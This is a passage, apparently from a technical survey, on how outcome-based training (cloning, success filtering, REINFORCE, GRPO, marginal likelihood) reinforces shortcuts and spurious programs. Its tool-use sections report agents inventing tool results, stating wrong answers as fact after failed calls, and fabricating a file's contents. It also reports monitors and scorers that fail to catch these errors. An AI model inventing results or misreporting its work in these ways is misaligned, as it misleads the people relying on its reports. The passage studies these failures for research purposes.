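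ESPER earned the full 1.0 in the gambling task, where ordinary conditioning earned about zero. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, with a maximum score of 1, ESPER scored 0.81 and ordinary conditioning 0.57. Using all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve ordinary conditioning. But ESPER has to learn a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training is sensitive to settings. An established method that estimates the value of each action also earned 1.0 in the gambling task, so the failure comes from conditioning on the outcome, not from using recordings.

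Training a model to imitate only the successful runs has the same flaw. Suppose half of an agent's recorded runs check a file's name before using it and always succeed, while the other half guess the name and succeed 80% of the time. Discarding the failures only reduces the share of runs that guess from 50% to 44%, and in all of those that remain, the guess was right.

### Reporting results without running the tool

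A language agent normally works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, a surrounding program runs the tool, and the program adds the result to the text the model reads next. If the program doesn't stop the model after the call, the model can keep writing and make up the result.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found runs in which models reported results without any tool having run. The study covered 13 models, mostly older ones such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, and the share of such runs ranged from 0 to 42.5% depending on the model. The surrounding program ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, so a tool call written just before the answer never ran. Among the proprietary models, 469 runs had no executed call, and in 462 of them the model had written a call and a final answer in one go. In those runs, the models wrote what normally follows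 a tool call in a transcript without waiting for the tool to run.

The surrounding program is partly responsible, and a rule that stops the model at the end of each tool call would prevent most of these cases. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this program, but in 93.5% when it used its own built-in call format.

Invented results can be hard to detect from the answer alone. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 94% of the runs that Gurram could check against the tools' true outputs. A scoring rule that looked for words from a reference answer still marked 63.4% of the model's answers correct, because they mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram compared the answers with what the tools would have returned, only 5.6% were correct. A reward based on the scoring rule would have encouraged the model to keep inventing results.

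Invented results are much rarer when the program waits for the tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool. The tool's answer differed from what a model might remember, so a model that relied on memory would answer incorrectly. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result correctly 86.3% of the time. It skipped the call on 11.8% of questions, ignored the result on 1.7% and added invented information on 0.1%. Skipping the call was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which ignored the result on 30% of questions. Most of these models therefore use a clear result once they have it. But each question was a single exchange with a working tool, which is the easiest case for an agent.

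### Failures that look like results

The calculation for retries relies on agents noticing when something has gone wrong. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that missed its own error when a user asked about quality problems at a factory's bonding station. The agent queried a database for a station called BOND-1, which did not exist. The database returned no rows, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent, with no problems detected. In a controlled test with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers.

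Mistaken calls are also common when agents write software, but agents can often finish the task despite them. *StateMirror* (2026) reports that 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents contained at least one hallucinated tool call, meaning a call based on a false assumption about the environment. These calls appeared in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. Error messages very likely help agents recover.

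Agents can miss a wrong tool result when it looks plausible and comes without an error message. Gurram tested this by changing one detail in an agent's first tool call after the agent had written it, for example by replacing London with Manchester. When the altered call ran without an error, agents failed 186 of 277 tasks that the same model had got right without the change. The results often showed which city they were about, but the agents rarely repeated the call with the right one.

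Kaynar and colleagues compared different kinds of failure directly. Across 2,100 runs, their models stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 17.3% of the time, ranging from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rate depended heavily on what the failed tool returned:

| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Failure reported or no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the data missing | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
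| Corrupted output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Access to a file denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. Repeating the query would have returned incomplete data again, so the agent needed a different check, such as comparing the number of rows returned with the number in the full table.

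Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper difference between visible and hidden failures. Their tools never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, Gemini 2.5 Flash never invented a value or gave a false excuse. When the tool reported success, the model did one or the other in up to 45.3% of cases, with the highest rate when "REDACTED" appeared in place of the value.

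The models tested by Kaynar and colleagues made up answers in 15.3% of the runs where the system denied access, while Sethi and colleagues found no made-up answers after an explicit error. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value from a single tool, so after an error the model had nothing to do but report it. In a longer task, an agent can find other data and build a wrong answer from them. Sometimes it makes up the missing data. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that could not download a file, so it invented the contents and saved them on its own initiative.

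Sethi and colleagues also added one sentence to the model's instructions, requiring it to state whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. This reduced the rate of dishonest reports from 14.1% to 0.87%. Kaynar and colleagues had less success with an instruction to report missing data and never invent values. It reduced made-up answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but when part of the data was missing, the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. A model that is prompted to check can recognise "REDACTED" as a failed retrieval, but it may not notice that half of a sales table is missing.

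A second model that monitors the first has the same limitation. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that stepped in after errors and checked whether the values in the final answer appeared in the tools' outputs. It raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut made-up ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. But with partly missing data, made-up answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total computed from the wrong rows still matches the rows the agent received. Written reasoning seems to help agents notice problems. When the models acted without it, made-up answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

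### Training on tools that were really run

One way to teach a model to use tool results is to train it on transcripts in which the tools ran. These transcripts contain both the model's text and the tools' outputs, and ordinary next-token training would teach the model to predict both. After a call to a weather service, for example, the model would learn to write a likely temperature, when it should leave that to the service.

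Developers avoid this by masking the tool outputs, which means leaving them out of the loss. Training then maximises

$$\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for text the agent wrote and 0 for text that came from a tool. The outputs stay in $x_{<t}$, so the model still reads them. If the service returned 31 degrees, the model gets no credit for predicting "31" as the tool's output, but it does get credit for writing "31" in its answer afterwards. It learns to copy the temperature from the result instead of guessing it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolOmni*, mask tool outputs in both supervised and reinforcement learning, so that the model doesn't learn to predict the environment.

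Even with masking, the loss still includes the calls themselves, which can teach a model to guess. Suppose a user asks about "the bonding station" and the recorded call contains the station's exact identifier. If an earlier lookup returned that identifier, the model learns to copy it. If the identifier appears nowhere earlier in the transcript, the model learns to make one up.

Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, reduce this risk by building the sequence of calls first. Their program checks that inputs which should come from earlier tools are available, runs the whole sequence, and only then has a language model write a question that the sequence answers. They trained two sizes of the model Qwen3.5 on 1,000 of these examples, with these results in percent:

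| Model | Gave an answer | Matched the reference numbers | Called tools that don't exist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, before training | 41.0 | 5.5 | 3.19 |
| 4B, after | 59.5 | 9.8 | 0.23 |
| 9B, before training | 53.5 | 5.9 | 0.08 |
| 9B, after | 86.0 | 8.3 | 0.07 |

The models gave answers much more often, but the numbers in those answers still rarely matched the reference. Ouajdi and colleagues did not train a model on similar transcripts with invented tool outputs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from running the tools rather than from seeing examples in the right format.

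The models in the table learned only from the calls and final answers. When Ouajdi and colleagues also trained the 9B model on written reasoning, the share of tasks it answered fell to 17.5%, below the 53.5% it answered before any training. They suggest this may be because another language model wrote the reasoning afterwards, to explain calls whose results it already knew. Such reasoning can justify a call by its result, which an agent can't know when deciding whether to make the call.

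The program also discarded the 616 sequences in which a call failed and kept only the 2,587 in which every call worked. This is the selection problem that Paster and colleagues identified, applied to tools. The transcripts used for training therefore contain no examples of what to do with a result that can't be trusted.

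## How reinforcement learning changes the training signal

A recording of an expert shows only what followed from the expert's choices. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own choices, the environment responds to them, and training depends on how the run turns out. A model that guesses which of two boxes holds the prize picks the wrong one half the time. A model that adds up only half of a sales table reports the wrong total and gets no reward, provided the scorer has the correct total.

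The reward still measures only the result, so training can't remove a shortcut that always produces the right result. Whether it removes other shortcuts depends on how much reward they lead to and on what else the model tries.

### The policy gradient

Expected reward is a sum over all the runs the model might produce:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this is the total probability of the runs that end correctly, however they get there. To raise it, training needs the gradient, which is the direction of change in $\theta$ that increases $J$ fastest. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

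$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau).$$

The probability of a run is a product of the probabilities of the model's actions and of the environment's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the environment's responses don't contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero, which leaves

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

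Williams (1992) proved in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* that updates of this form follow the gradient of expected reward on average, and named the method REINFORCE. A training program can estimate the gradient by running the model, recording its actions, and multiplying the gradient of their log-probability by the reward. This requires no description of how the environment works, and the reward can come from software tests or a person's judgment.

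The behaviour cloning gradient, $\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid h^*_t)$, has the same form as the policy gradient in reinforcement learning. But in reinforcement learning, the actions and histories come from the model, and the reward determines how strongly training reinforces the actions. A kart that drifts to the edge of the track therefore gets training there. A policy that only repeats the car's previous action matched 99% of the driver's recorded actions, but it never moves the car from a standstill and earns no reward.

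Luck also matters less, because expected reward includes the runs where a guess fails as well as those where it works. Selecting the successful runs of the agent that guessed file names cut the share of guesses only from 50% to 44%. But the trainer can repeat the process by training the model on those successes, having it produce new runs, and selecting again. If a guess still works 80% of the time, each round multiplies the odds of guessing by 0.8, and after ten rounds the model guesses in only about 10% of runs.

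The drawback is that this signal is noisy, because every action in a run gets the same weight, even those that contributed nothing. Only averaging over many runs separates the useful actions from the rest. Williams reports that REINFORCE is generally very slow even when it works, and especially slow when a single reward arrives at the end of many steps.

### To read or to guess

Suppose the answer to each question is in a file, and the answer is 7 in three quarters of the files. The model first either opens the file or skips it, then answers, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right. It currently opens the file with probability $p = 0.1$. When it skips the file, it answers 7 and receives an average reward of 0.75.

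Let a single number $z$ control the decision, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the log-probability of the action taken is then $1-p$ if the model opens the file and $-p$ if it doesn't. Averaging over the two cases gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = p(1-p)\,V_{\text{read}} - (1-p)\,p\,V_{\text{blind}} = p(1-p)\,(V_{\text{read}} - V_{\text{blind}}),$$

where $V_{\text{read}}$ and $V_{\text{blind}}$ are the average rewards with and without reading. If the model always answers correctly after reading, the gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.75), or +0.0225, and training makes reading more common. The sign depends on what the model can do with the file:

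| Situation | Reward after reading | Reward without reading | Gradient from reward | Gradient from cloning an expert who reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model can use what it reads | 1 | 0.75 | +0.0225 | 0.9 |
| It can't use it well yet | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.0225 | 0.9 |
| Every answer is 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The last two columns can be compared by sign but not by size, because one gradient is of reward and the other is of log-likelihood. The recorded expert always opens the file, so cloning pushes with strength $1-p$ towards opening it, regardless of how valuable the contents are.

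Cloning is therefore the more reliable way to get a model to open files, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses their contents. When every answer is 7, a cloned model can reach the lowest possible training loss by opening every file, ignoring the contents and answering 7. Reward reinforces reading only if reading leads to better answers. That is what a trainer wants in the first row of the table, but it is a problem in the second.

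### Baselines and groups

A single run gives a poor estimate of this gradient. In the first row, the estimate from one run has a standard deviation of 0.295, thirteen times the gradient. Averaging about 170 runs reduces the standard deviation to the size of the gradient.

Much of this noise is avoidable. A correct blind answer earns 1 and so pushes against reading, although the model would usually have been right anyway. An incorrect blind answer earns 0 and has no effect, although it is the best evidence that guessing is a bad idea. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, often an estimate of the average reward, and weight each run by $R(\tau) - b$. This doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1:

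$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h) = \nabla\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a baseline can depend on the situation without biasing the gradient, and that it often reduces the variance. In the example, using the average reward of 0.775 as the baseline lowers the standard deviation to 0.073, so about ten runs are enough instead of 170. With this baseline, an incorrect blind answer pushes the model towards reading.

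Many methods train a second network, a critic, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which does without one. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and each answer gets a weight, or advantage, based on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this saves the memory a critic would use, and that GRPO often uses far more samples per question than earlier methods because an answer's weight depends entirely on the other answers.

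Suppose the model that can use what it reads makes eight runs on one question. If the answer is 7, every run is right whether or not it opened the file, so every advantage is zero. If the answer is 3 and one run opened the file, that run has an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each. GRPO therefore reinforces reading only on questions where guessing fails, and only if at least one run in the group reads the file. If each run opens the file with probability $p = 0.1$, 57% of groups of eight include such a run. Across all questions, about 14% of groups have nonzero advantages.

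Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact size of the update when rewards are only 0 or 1. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, it is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The score of an answer is the gradient of its log-probability, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average scores of the correct and incorrect answers. The update moves the model towards the correct answers and away from the incorrect ones. It is largest, other things equal, when half the answers in the group are correct, and it is zero when all or none are. The formula applies to the first update after sampling and leaves out the other terms that GRPO implementations add.

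If the model solves a problem with probability $q$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous, meaning all correct or all wrong, with probability $q^G + (1-q)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. With groups of eight, 44% of the groups would be unanimous. About 11% of the problems had 64 successes or 64 failures, and Bay and Yearick count these as giving no training signal at any group size. Some of these problems may have success rates close to but not exactly 0 or 1, though, so much larger groups could still contain both successes and failures.

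Variants of GRPO treat $\sigma$ differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, which gives relatively less weight to very easy and very hard problems, and DAPO replaces unanimous groups with new ones. In a simulation with 6,000 problems, the success rate on the hardest quarter rose to 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Each simulated problem had its own parameter, so the experiment can't show what a network would carry over from one problem to another.

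None of these variants distinguishes between groups that are unanimous for different reasons. Eight runs that all read the file get the same rewards as eight that all guessed 7, and the comparison within the group is zero in both cases.

### Conditions for avoiding the shortcut

The gradient $p(1-p)(V_{\text{read}}-V_{\text{blind}})$ implies three conditions for reward to remove a blind policy. Blind answers must earn less than the best alternative. The model must sometimes read the input, or $p$ is close to zero and so is the gradient. The model must also be able to use what it reads, or $V_{\text{read}}$ stays below $V_{\text{blind}}$.

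Whether blind answers earn less reward depends on the questions and the scoring. If every answer is 7, more sampling won't help. A penalty of more than 0.25 for the time it takes to open a file would also make guessing the better policy, even for a model that reads perfectly. Similarly, wrong procedures earn less only if the questions and scoring expose them. The digit model that swaps 1 and 2 earns full reward on pairs that sum to 3, so reinforcement learning on those pairs wouldn't correct it, just as supervised training didn't.

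Exploration can fail even when reading earns more reward. If the model reads with probability $p = 0.001$, the gradient in the favourable case is only 0.00025, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight runs include one that reads. Early chance results can also steer the model away from reading. Williams describes a simple form of REINFORCE that always ends up committed to one action and can commit to the worse one, even though its average update favours the better. Without a baseline, each correct guess made without reading makes reading less likely, and at $p = 0.1$ the model goes 20 runs without reading 12% of the time.

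The need to use what it reads is harder to pin down, because the model can learn this during training. Suppose reading earns $q$, which starts at 0.5, and a second adjustable number controls $q$ in the same way that $z$ controls $p$. Its gradient is $p\,q(1-q)$, so the skill improves only as fast as the model reads, while reading becomes rarer as long as $q$ is below 0.75. The outcome depends on which changes faster. If training follows the exact average gradient, the share of runs that read when $q$ finally reaches 0.75 is:

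| Share of runs that read at the start | Skill learns as fast as the choice | Skill learns ten times more slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 89% | 81% |

If the skill is easy to learn, the model recovers from the bad start, because the share of runs in which it reads the files falls only from 10% to 6% before reading starts to increase reward. With a harder skill, that share falls to about one run in 2,000. Exact gradients would still eventually make reading more frequent, but in practice only 0.4% of groups of eight runs would include one that reads the files. Starting from a model that already reads them 90% of the time avoids the problem. Cloning an expert can produce such a model even if it doesn't teach the model what the files are for, and reward can then reinforce whatever use the model makes of them.

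### Partial credit

Researchers working on structured prediction met the same difficulties in the 2010s, when they used whole-sequence scores such as BLEU as rewards. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a critic to estimate the final score that each possible next word would lead to. Unlike the actor, the model that produced the translation, the critic received the correct translation as an input.

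Using a critic deals with the weakness of scheduled sampling. If the model has written "a boat" where the target is "a small boat sank", the critic can give "sank" a higher value than a second "boat", and no expert has to supply the continuation. On English–French translation, combining this method with likelihood training raised BLEU from 29.3 to 30.9 when the model took the most probable word at each step. When the model searched more widely for the best sentence, the gain was only 0.4.

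Bahdanau and colleagues also started from a model trained by likelihood, partly because a random one would give the critic little to learn from. The actor's choices tended to become deterministic, which made the gradient vanish, just as $p(1-p)$ does when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. They also found that adding the likelihood objective back into training helped.

Norouzi and colleagues trained the model by ordinary likelihood on altered versions of the target, drawn with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\tau$ here sets how much the targets are altered. In speech recognition, this reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 19.9%, and it worked best when almost every target contained some errors. The method needs no exploration because it never samples from the model. But this also means the model never acts, so it couldn't learn how to move a head along a tape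 or that opening a file is useful.

Scores like these give partial credit, which makes good outputs easier to find but also raises the reward for blind ones. On the tapes with three random symbols from an alphabet of two, a blind policy averages ⅛ if only a perfect output is rewarded and ½ if the reward is the share of correct symbols. The second reward gives an untrained model more to learn from, but leaves a smaller gap in average reward between guessing and reading the tape.

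### Tape readers that counted their steps

Experiments with the tape machine in 2015 showed that a learned procedure can earn full reward and still be wrong. Zaremba and colleagues trained some controllers by giving them the correct actions and others by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Both kinds of controller learned which symbols to write by ordinary supervised training.

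In the reversal task, the head should turn around at the end marker. Larger controllers with an internal memory, trained on sequences of up to ten symbols, instead learned to turn around after at most ten steps. On a sequence of 35, they no longer clearly favored either direction.

On the training tapes, a rule that turns at the marker gives the same outputs as a rule that turns at the marker or after ten steps. The two rules also make the same moves, so supplying the correct actions doesn't help distinguish them. Zaremba and colleagues found length-dependent procedures like the second rule under both kinds of training and blamed the controller, not the learning method.

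A simpler controller couldn't make this mistake. It had no internal memory with which to count steps, and presumably told the two directions apart from its last move. Zaremba and colleagues ran Q-learning ten times in each setting and counted a run as a success if the controller got 50 test sequences of 100 symbols entirely right. These are the percentages for reversal:

| Controller | Standard Q-learning | Improved Q-learning |
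| --- | --- | --- |
| With memory | 0 | 0 |
| Without memory | 0 | 100 |

The improved version adjusted for the number of symbols still to write and relied more on rewards actually received than on estimates. Neither controller succeeded without these changes, so the learning method mattered, but the controller with memory failed even with them. Removing the memory wouldn't work for every task, because addition requires the machine to remember what to carry.

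These experiments also show why a model has to be able to use what it reads. At the start of training, the controller can move the head to the right place and still get no reward because it writes the wrong symbol. The same move gets a reward later, once the controller has learned which symbol to write. Q-learning assumes that an action's value stays the same, and Zaremba and colleagues identify this change in value as one of the main difficulties.

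Lucky guesses can slow training too. When Zaremba and colleagues varied the number base for addition, the median training time was 250 minutes in base 2 (apparently the time limit) and 14 to 31 minutes in bases 3 to 10. Base 2 was slowest even though it has a much smaller addition table to learn. A controller that looks in the wrong place still writes the right binary digit about half the time, and the reward then reinforces the wrong moves. Zaremba and colleagues concluded that a rare but reliable reward is better than a frequent but noisy one. However, the evidence is uneven, since the times for adding three numbers followed no clear pattern.

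### Short guesses and long workings

Large language models start reinforcement learning after extensive training on text, which may already contain the right procedure. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, study this situation using a task in which a model must determine the parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an odd number of ones).

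For the bits 1 0 1 1 0, a short answer is 1, because the number of 1s is odd. A long answer gives the running result after each bit, 1 1 0 1 1, and the last of these is the answer. Each step in the long answer is easy because it combines one new bit with the previous result. Learning to find the parity of many bits in a single step is believed to require exponentially many examples. All the training answers are correct, but only a share $p$ are long.

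A transformer trained on this mixture with next-token prediction quickly learned the long form. It also learned how often each form occurs, so it wrote long, correct answers with probability $p$ and short guesses the rest of the time. If $p$ is 25%, its sampled answers are right 62.5% of the time.

When the model instead takes the most probable token at each step, it can do worse. A long answer starts with the first bit of the input, and a short guess matches that bit half the time. After writing that bit, the model is either in a long answer, with weight $p$, or at the end of a short one, with weight $(1-p)/2$. Stopping is more likely if

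$$\frac{1-p}{2} > p, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < \tfrac13.$$

Below this threshold, the model always stops after one bit and is right half the time, even though it has learned a perfect method. With 50 bits, when 25% of the answers were long, the transformers were still guessing after more than ten million examples, but with 11 or 12 bits, next-token training eventually succeeded.

Reinforcement learning corrected this almost immediately. The model's long answers are always right and its short ones are right half the time, so keeping only the correct answers doubles the odds of a long one. If 25% of answers are long, one round raises the share to 40%, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1%, passing the threshold takes six rounds. In experiments with 50 bits, GRPO, REINFORCE and STaR (which trains on the model's own correct answers) all took the model from guessing to 100% accuracy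 after a small number of additional samples, and its answers grew from one bit to 50. STaR was unstable in one setting.

Filtering the original training data for correct answers would have changed nothing, because the short answers there were all correct too. Short answers are unreliable only when the model writes them, and the original data doesn't show this, so the training needs the model's own answers. STaR trains on those answers with ordinary next-token prediction, so the improvement doesn't depend on a special kind of update.

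The same calculation applies to the files. If the model can use what it reads, each round of selection multiplies the odds of reading by $V_{\text{read}}/V_{\text{blind}}$, or 4/3, so reading rises from 10% to more than half in eight rounds. If reading earns only 0.5, the odds shrink by a third each round. Parity is an especially favourable case because guesses earn so much less than long answers. On ordinary mathematics questions, short answers may often be right and long ones wrong.

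Tsilivis and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simpler model, which can learn parity with a reasonable amount of training if long answers aren't exponentially rare. But the model has to learn the long method from the training data first, and reward only makes the model use it. In one experiment on multiplying seven-digit numbers, 10% of the examples had worked solutions, but the model still hadn't learned to carry out the long method after 38 hours of computation, and reinforcement learning then failed too.

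Tsilivis and colleagues ran a more realistic test with a pretrained language model, Llama 3.2 3B. They fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on worked solutions to every problem. The first model kept improving after that, producing answers that were unlike those in the fine-tuning data and probably drew on what it had learned in pretraining.

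On the parity task, starting reinforcement learning too early sometimes made the answers longer without making the model reliable. Cancelling mistakes may be part of the reason. Suppose the model gets each of 50 steps wrong 2% of the time, and each mistake flips every later result until another mistake flips them back. Then only 36% of its long answers are free of mistakes, but 56% end in the right bit. Guesses are right 50% of the time, so long answers are barely better, and the odds of writing one grow by a factor of only 1.13 per round. If the reward depends only on the final bit, more than a third of the reinforced long answers contain mistakes that cancelled out.

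## Programs rewarded for the wrong reasons

Programs can be right by accident in many more ways than parity answers can. Researchers in semantic parsing, which translates instructions or questions into programs, ran into this problem with both supervised and reinforcement learning.

Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, trained a network on instructions about small scenes. In one, the man in the yellow hat must move to the left of a woman in blue. The intended program is `move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))`. But the man also wears a red shirt and ends up in position 1, so `move(hasShirt(red), 1)` produces the same final scene. The training data include the scenes before and after the move but no program, so both programs fit. The second is spurious, like a reasoning shortcut, and a model that learns from it will associate "yellow hat" with red shirts.

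Guu and colleagues found that, on average, at least 1,600 programs per example reached the right final state, and almost all were spurious. A program can identify a person by hat, shirt or position and can describe the destination in several ways. These options multiply when there is more than one action, so if 40 programs produce the first of two moves and 40 produce the second, 1,600 combinations produce both.

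### Reward and likelihood on one example

Write $z$ for a program, and let $R(z)$ be 1 if it produces the target $y$ from the input $x$ and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward,

$$\sum_z R(z)\,p_\theta(z\mid x).$$

Supervised learning can't maximise the likelihood of the correct program, because nobody has written it down. It can maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the target added up over every program that might have produced it:

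$$p_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_z p(y\mid z)\,p_\theta(z\mid x)$$

A program always gives the same result on the same scene, so $p(y\mid z)$ is 1 if $z$ produces the target and 0 if it doesn't. This is the same as $R(z)$, so the two sums are equal. A model that always writes `move(hasShirt(red), 1)` for this example gets a perfect score on both.

The objectives differ only in how they combine examples. Reinforcement learning adds up the probabilities of success, while maximum marginal likelihood multiplies them, or equivalently adds their logarithms. Both gradients have the form

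$$\sum_z q(z)\,R(z)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(z\mid x),$$

and the weights are

$$q_{\text{RL}}(z) = p_\theta(z\mid x), \qquad q_{\text{MML}}(z) = \frac{R(z)\,p_\theta(z\mid x)}{\sum_{z'} R(z')\,p_\theta(z'\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the model gives the spurious program a probability of 0.1 and the correct one 0.001, and no other program succeeds. Expected reward uses these probabilities as weights, while marginal likelihood rescales them to sum to 1, giving about 0.99 and 0.01. In both cases about 99% of the weight goes to the spurious program, although both programs earn the same reward. Rescaling helps on hard examples. If the successful programs have a combined probability of 0.0001, their total weight is 0.0001 under expected reward but 1 under marginal likelihood.

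The correct program may never catch up. Imagine a model with a separate adjustable number for each program, like the $z$ that controlled whether the model opened a file. An exact step on expected reward changes a successful program's number in proportion to

$$p_\theta(z\mid x)\,(1-J),$$

where $J$ is the total probability of success. The spurious program's number therefore rises 100 times as fast, and its lead grows with every step. Marginal likelihood divides both changes by $J$, which leaves their ratio the same.

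A real network shares its parameters across examples, which can help it learn the correct program. If many instructions mention a yellow hat, `hasHat(yellow)` earns a reward in all of them. The spurious programs vary between examples, since the man in the yellow hat may wear red in one scene and green in the next. Guu and colleagues point out that updates towards correct programs therefore reinforce each other, while updates towards spurious ones may cancel out. This only works if training finds the correct programs.

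### Short programs come first

The network writes a program as a list of tokens, with each function after its arguments. The spurious program, "red, hasShirt, 1, move", has four tokens, and the correct one, "yellow, hasHat, blue, hasShirt, leftOf, move", has six. If an untrained model chooses evenly among ten tokens at each step, it writes the spurious program with probability 1 in 10,000 and the correct one with probability 1 in a million. The spurious program starts out 100 times more likely because it is shorter, and training then increases its probability further.

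Methods based on marginal likelihood usually look for programs with beam search, which builds many programs at once and keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial ones at each step. Unlike sampling, beam search doesn't keep returning to the same program, but it still drops a correct program if the model assigns its first few tokens a low probability.

Liang, Berant and colleagues had this difficulty in *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016) with questions about Freebase, a database with 82 million entries. Their model's reward was the F1 score, which is high when a program returns most of the right answers and few wrong ones. With REINFORCE alone, the average F1 on validation questions was only 47.8.

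They then added a separate search with a wide beam. They stored the best program found so far for each question, trained a model on the stored programs as if they were targets, and searched again with the improved model. This reached a score of 60.1. Finally, they restarted REINFORCE from random weights but gave each stored program an extra 10% of the probability during training, which raised the score to 67.2.

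The method relies on the stored programs being correct, which nothing guarantees. If someone died in the town where they were born, a program that looks up their place of birth gives the right answer to a question about where they died. The search also kept the shortest program when several earned the same reward, which favours the kind of program that a model already finds too easily.

### More random search, more equal weights

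Guu and colleagues made two changes and called the result Randomer. The first was to fill some places in the beam at random instead of always taking the most probable continuation. This assumes that a few random choices can lead the search to the correct program. In Scene, the domain with people in hats and shirts, widening an ordinary beam from 32 to 128 programs lowered test accuracy from 20.1% to 13.9%. Keeping the beam at 32 and filling 15% of the places at random raised accuracy to 33.5%.

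The second change made the weights more equal:

$$q_\beta(z) = \frac{q_{\text{MML}}(z)^\beta}{\sum_{z'} q_{\text{MML}}(z')^\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is ordinary marginal likelihood, and with $\beta = 0$ every successful program counts equally. In the 100-to-1 example, the correct program gets 24% of the weight at $\beta = 0.25$ and 50% at $\beta = 0$. Equal weights make sense if the model's preferences among successful programs are mostly accidents of its initialization. Later in training those preferences contain information, and equal weights discard it.

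These are the percentages of test sequences, each with five instructions, that ended in the right state:

| Domain | REINFORCE | Marginal likelihood with beam search | Randomer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alchemy | 44.6 | 47.3 | 52.9 |
| Tangrams | 37.3 | 32.2 | 37.1 |
| Scene | 33.9 | 32.5 | 46.2 |

REINFORCE and marginal likelihood did about equally badly in Scene, and REINFORCE made no progress until Guu and colleagues added random actions. Randomer's advantage was largest in Scene, where a program can identify people in several ways. It had no advantage over REINFORCE in Tangrams, where a program can refer to an object only by its position. Equal weights alone, set by lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0, raised accuracy in Scene from 33.5% to 42.4% but cut it in Tangrams from 34.3% to 23.5%.

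Guu and colleagues also looked at what the models had learned from one training example, about a man in a purple shirt and a red hat. The model trained by marginal likelihood gave 89% of its probability to a program that moved the second person to position 2, which happened to produce the right result. The model trained with Randomer gave no program more than about 12%, but several of its most probable programs were correct. The marginal-likelihood model had both the higher expected reward and the higher likelihood on this example, but on test scenes it referred to people only by position, never by their clothes.

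### One program, four images

Programs are most often right by accident when there are only two possible answers. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) used a model that had to write a program to decide whether a statement about an image was true, such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall". A random program is right about half the time on this task.

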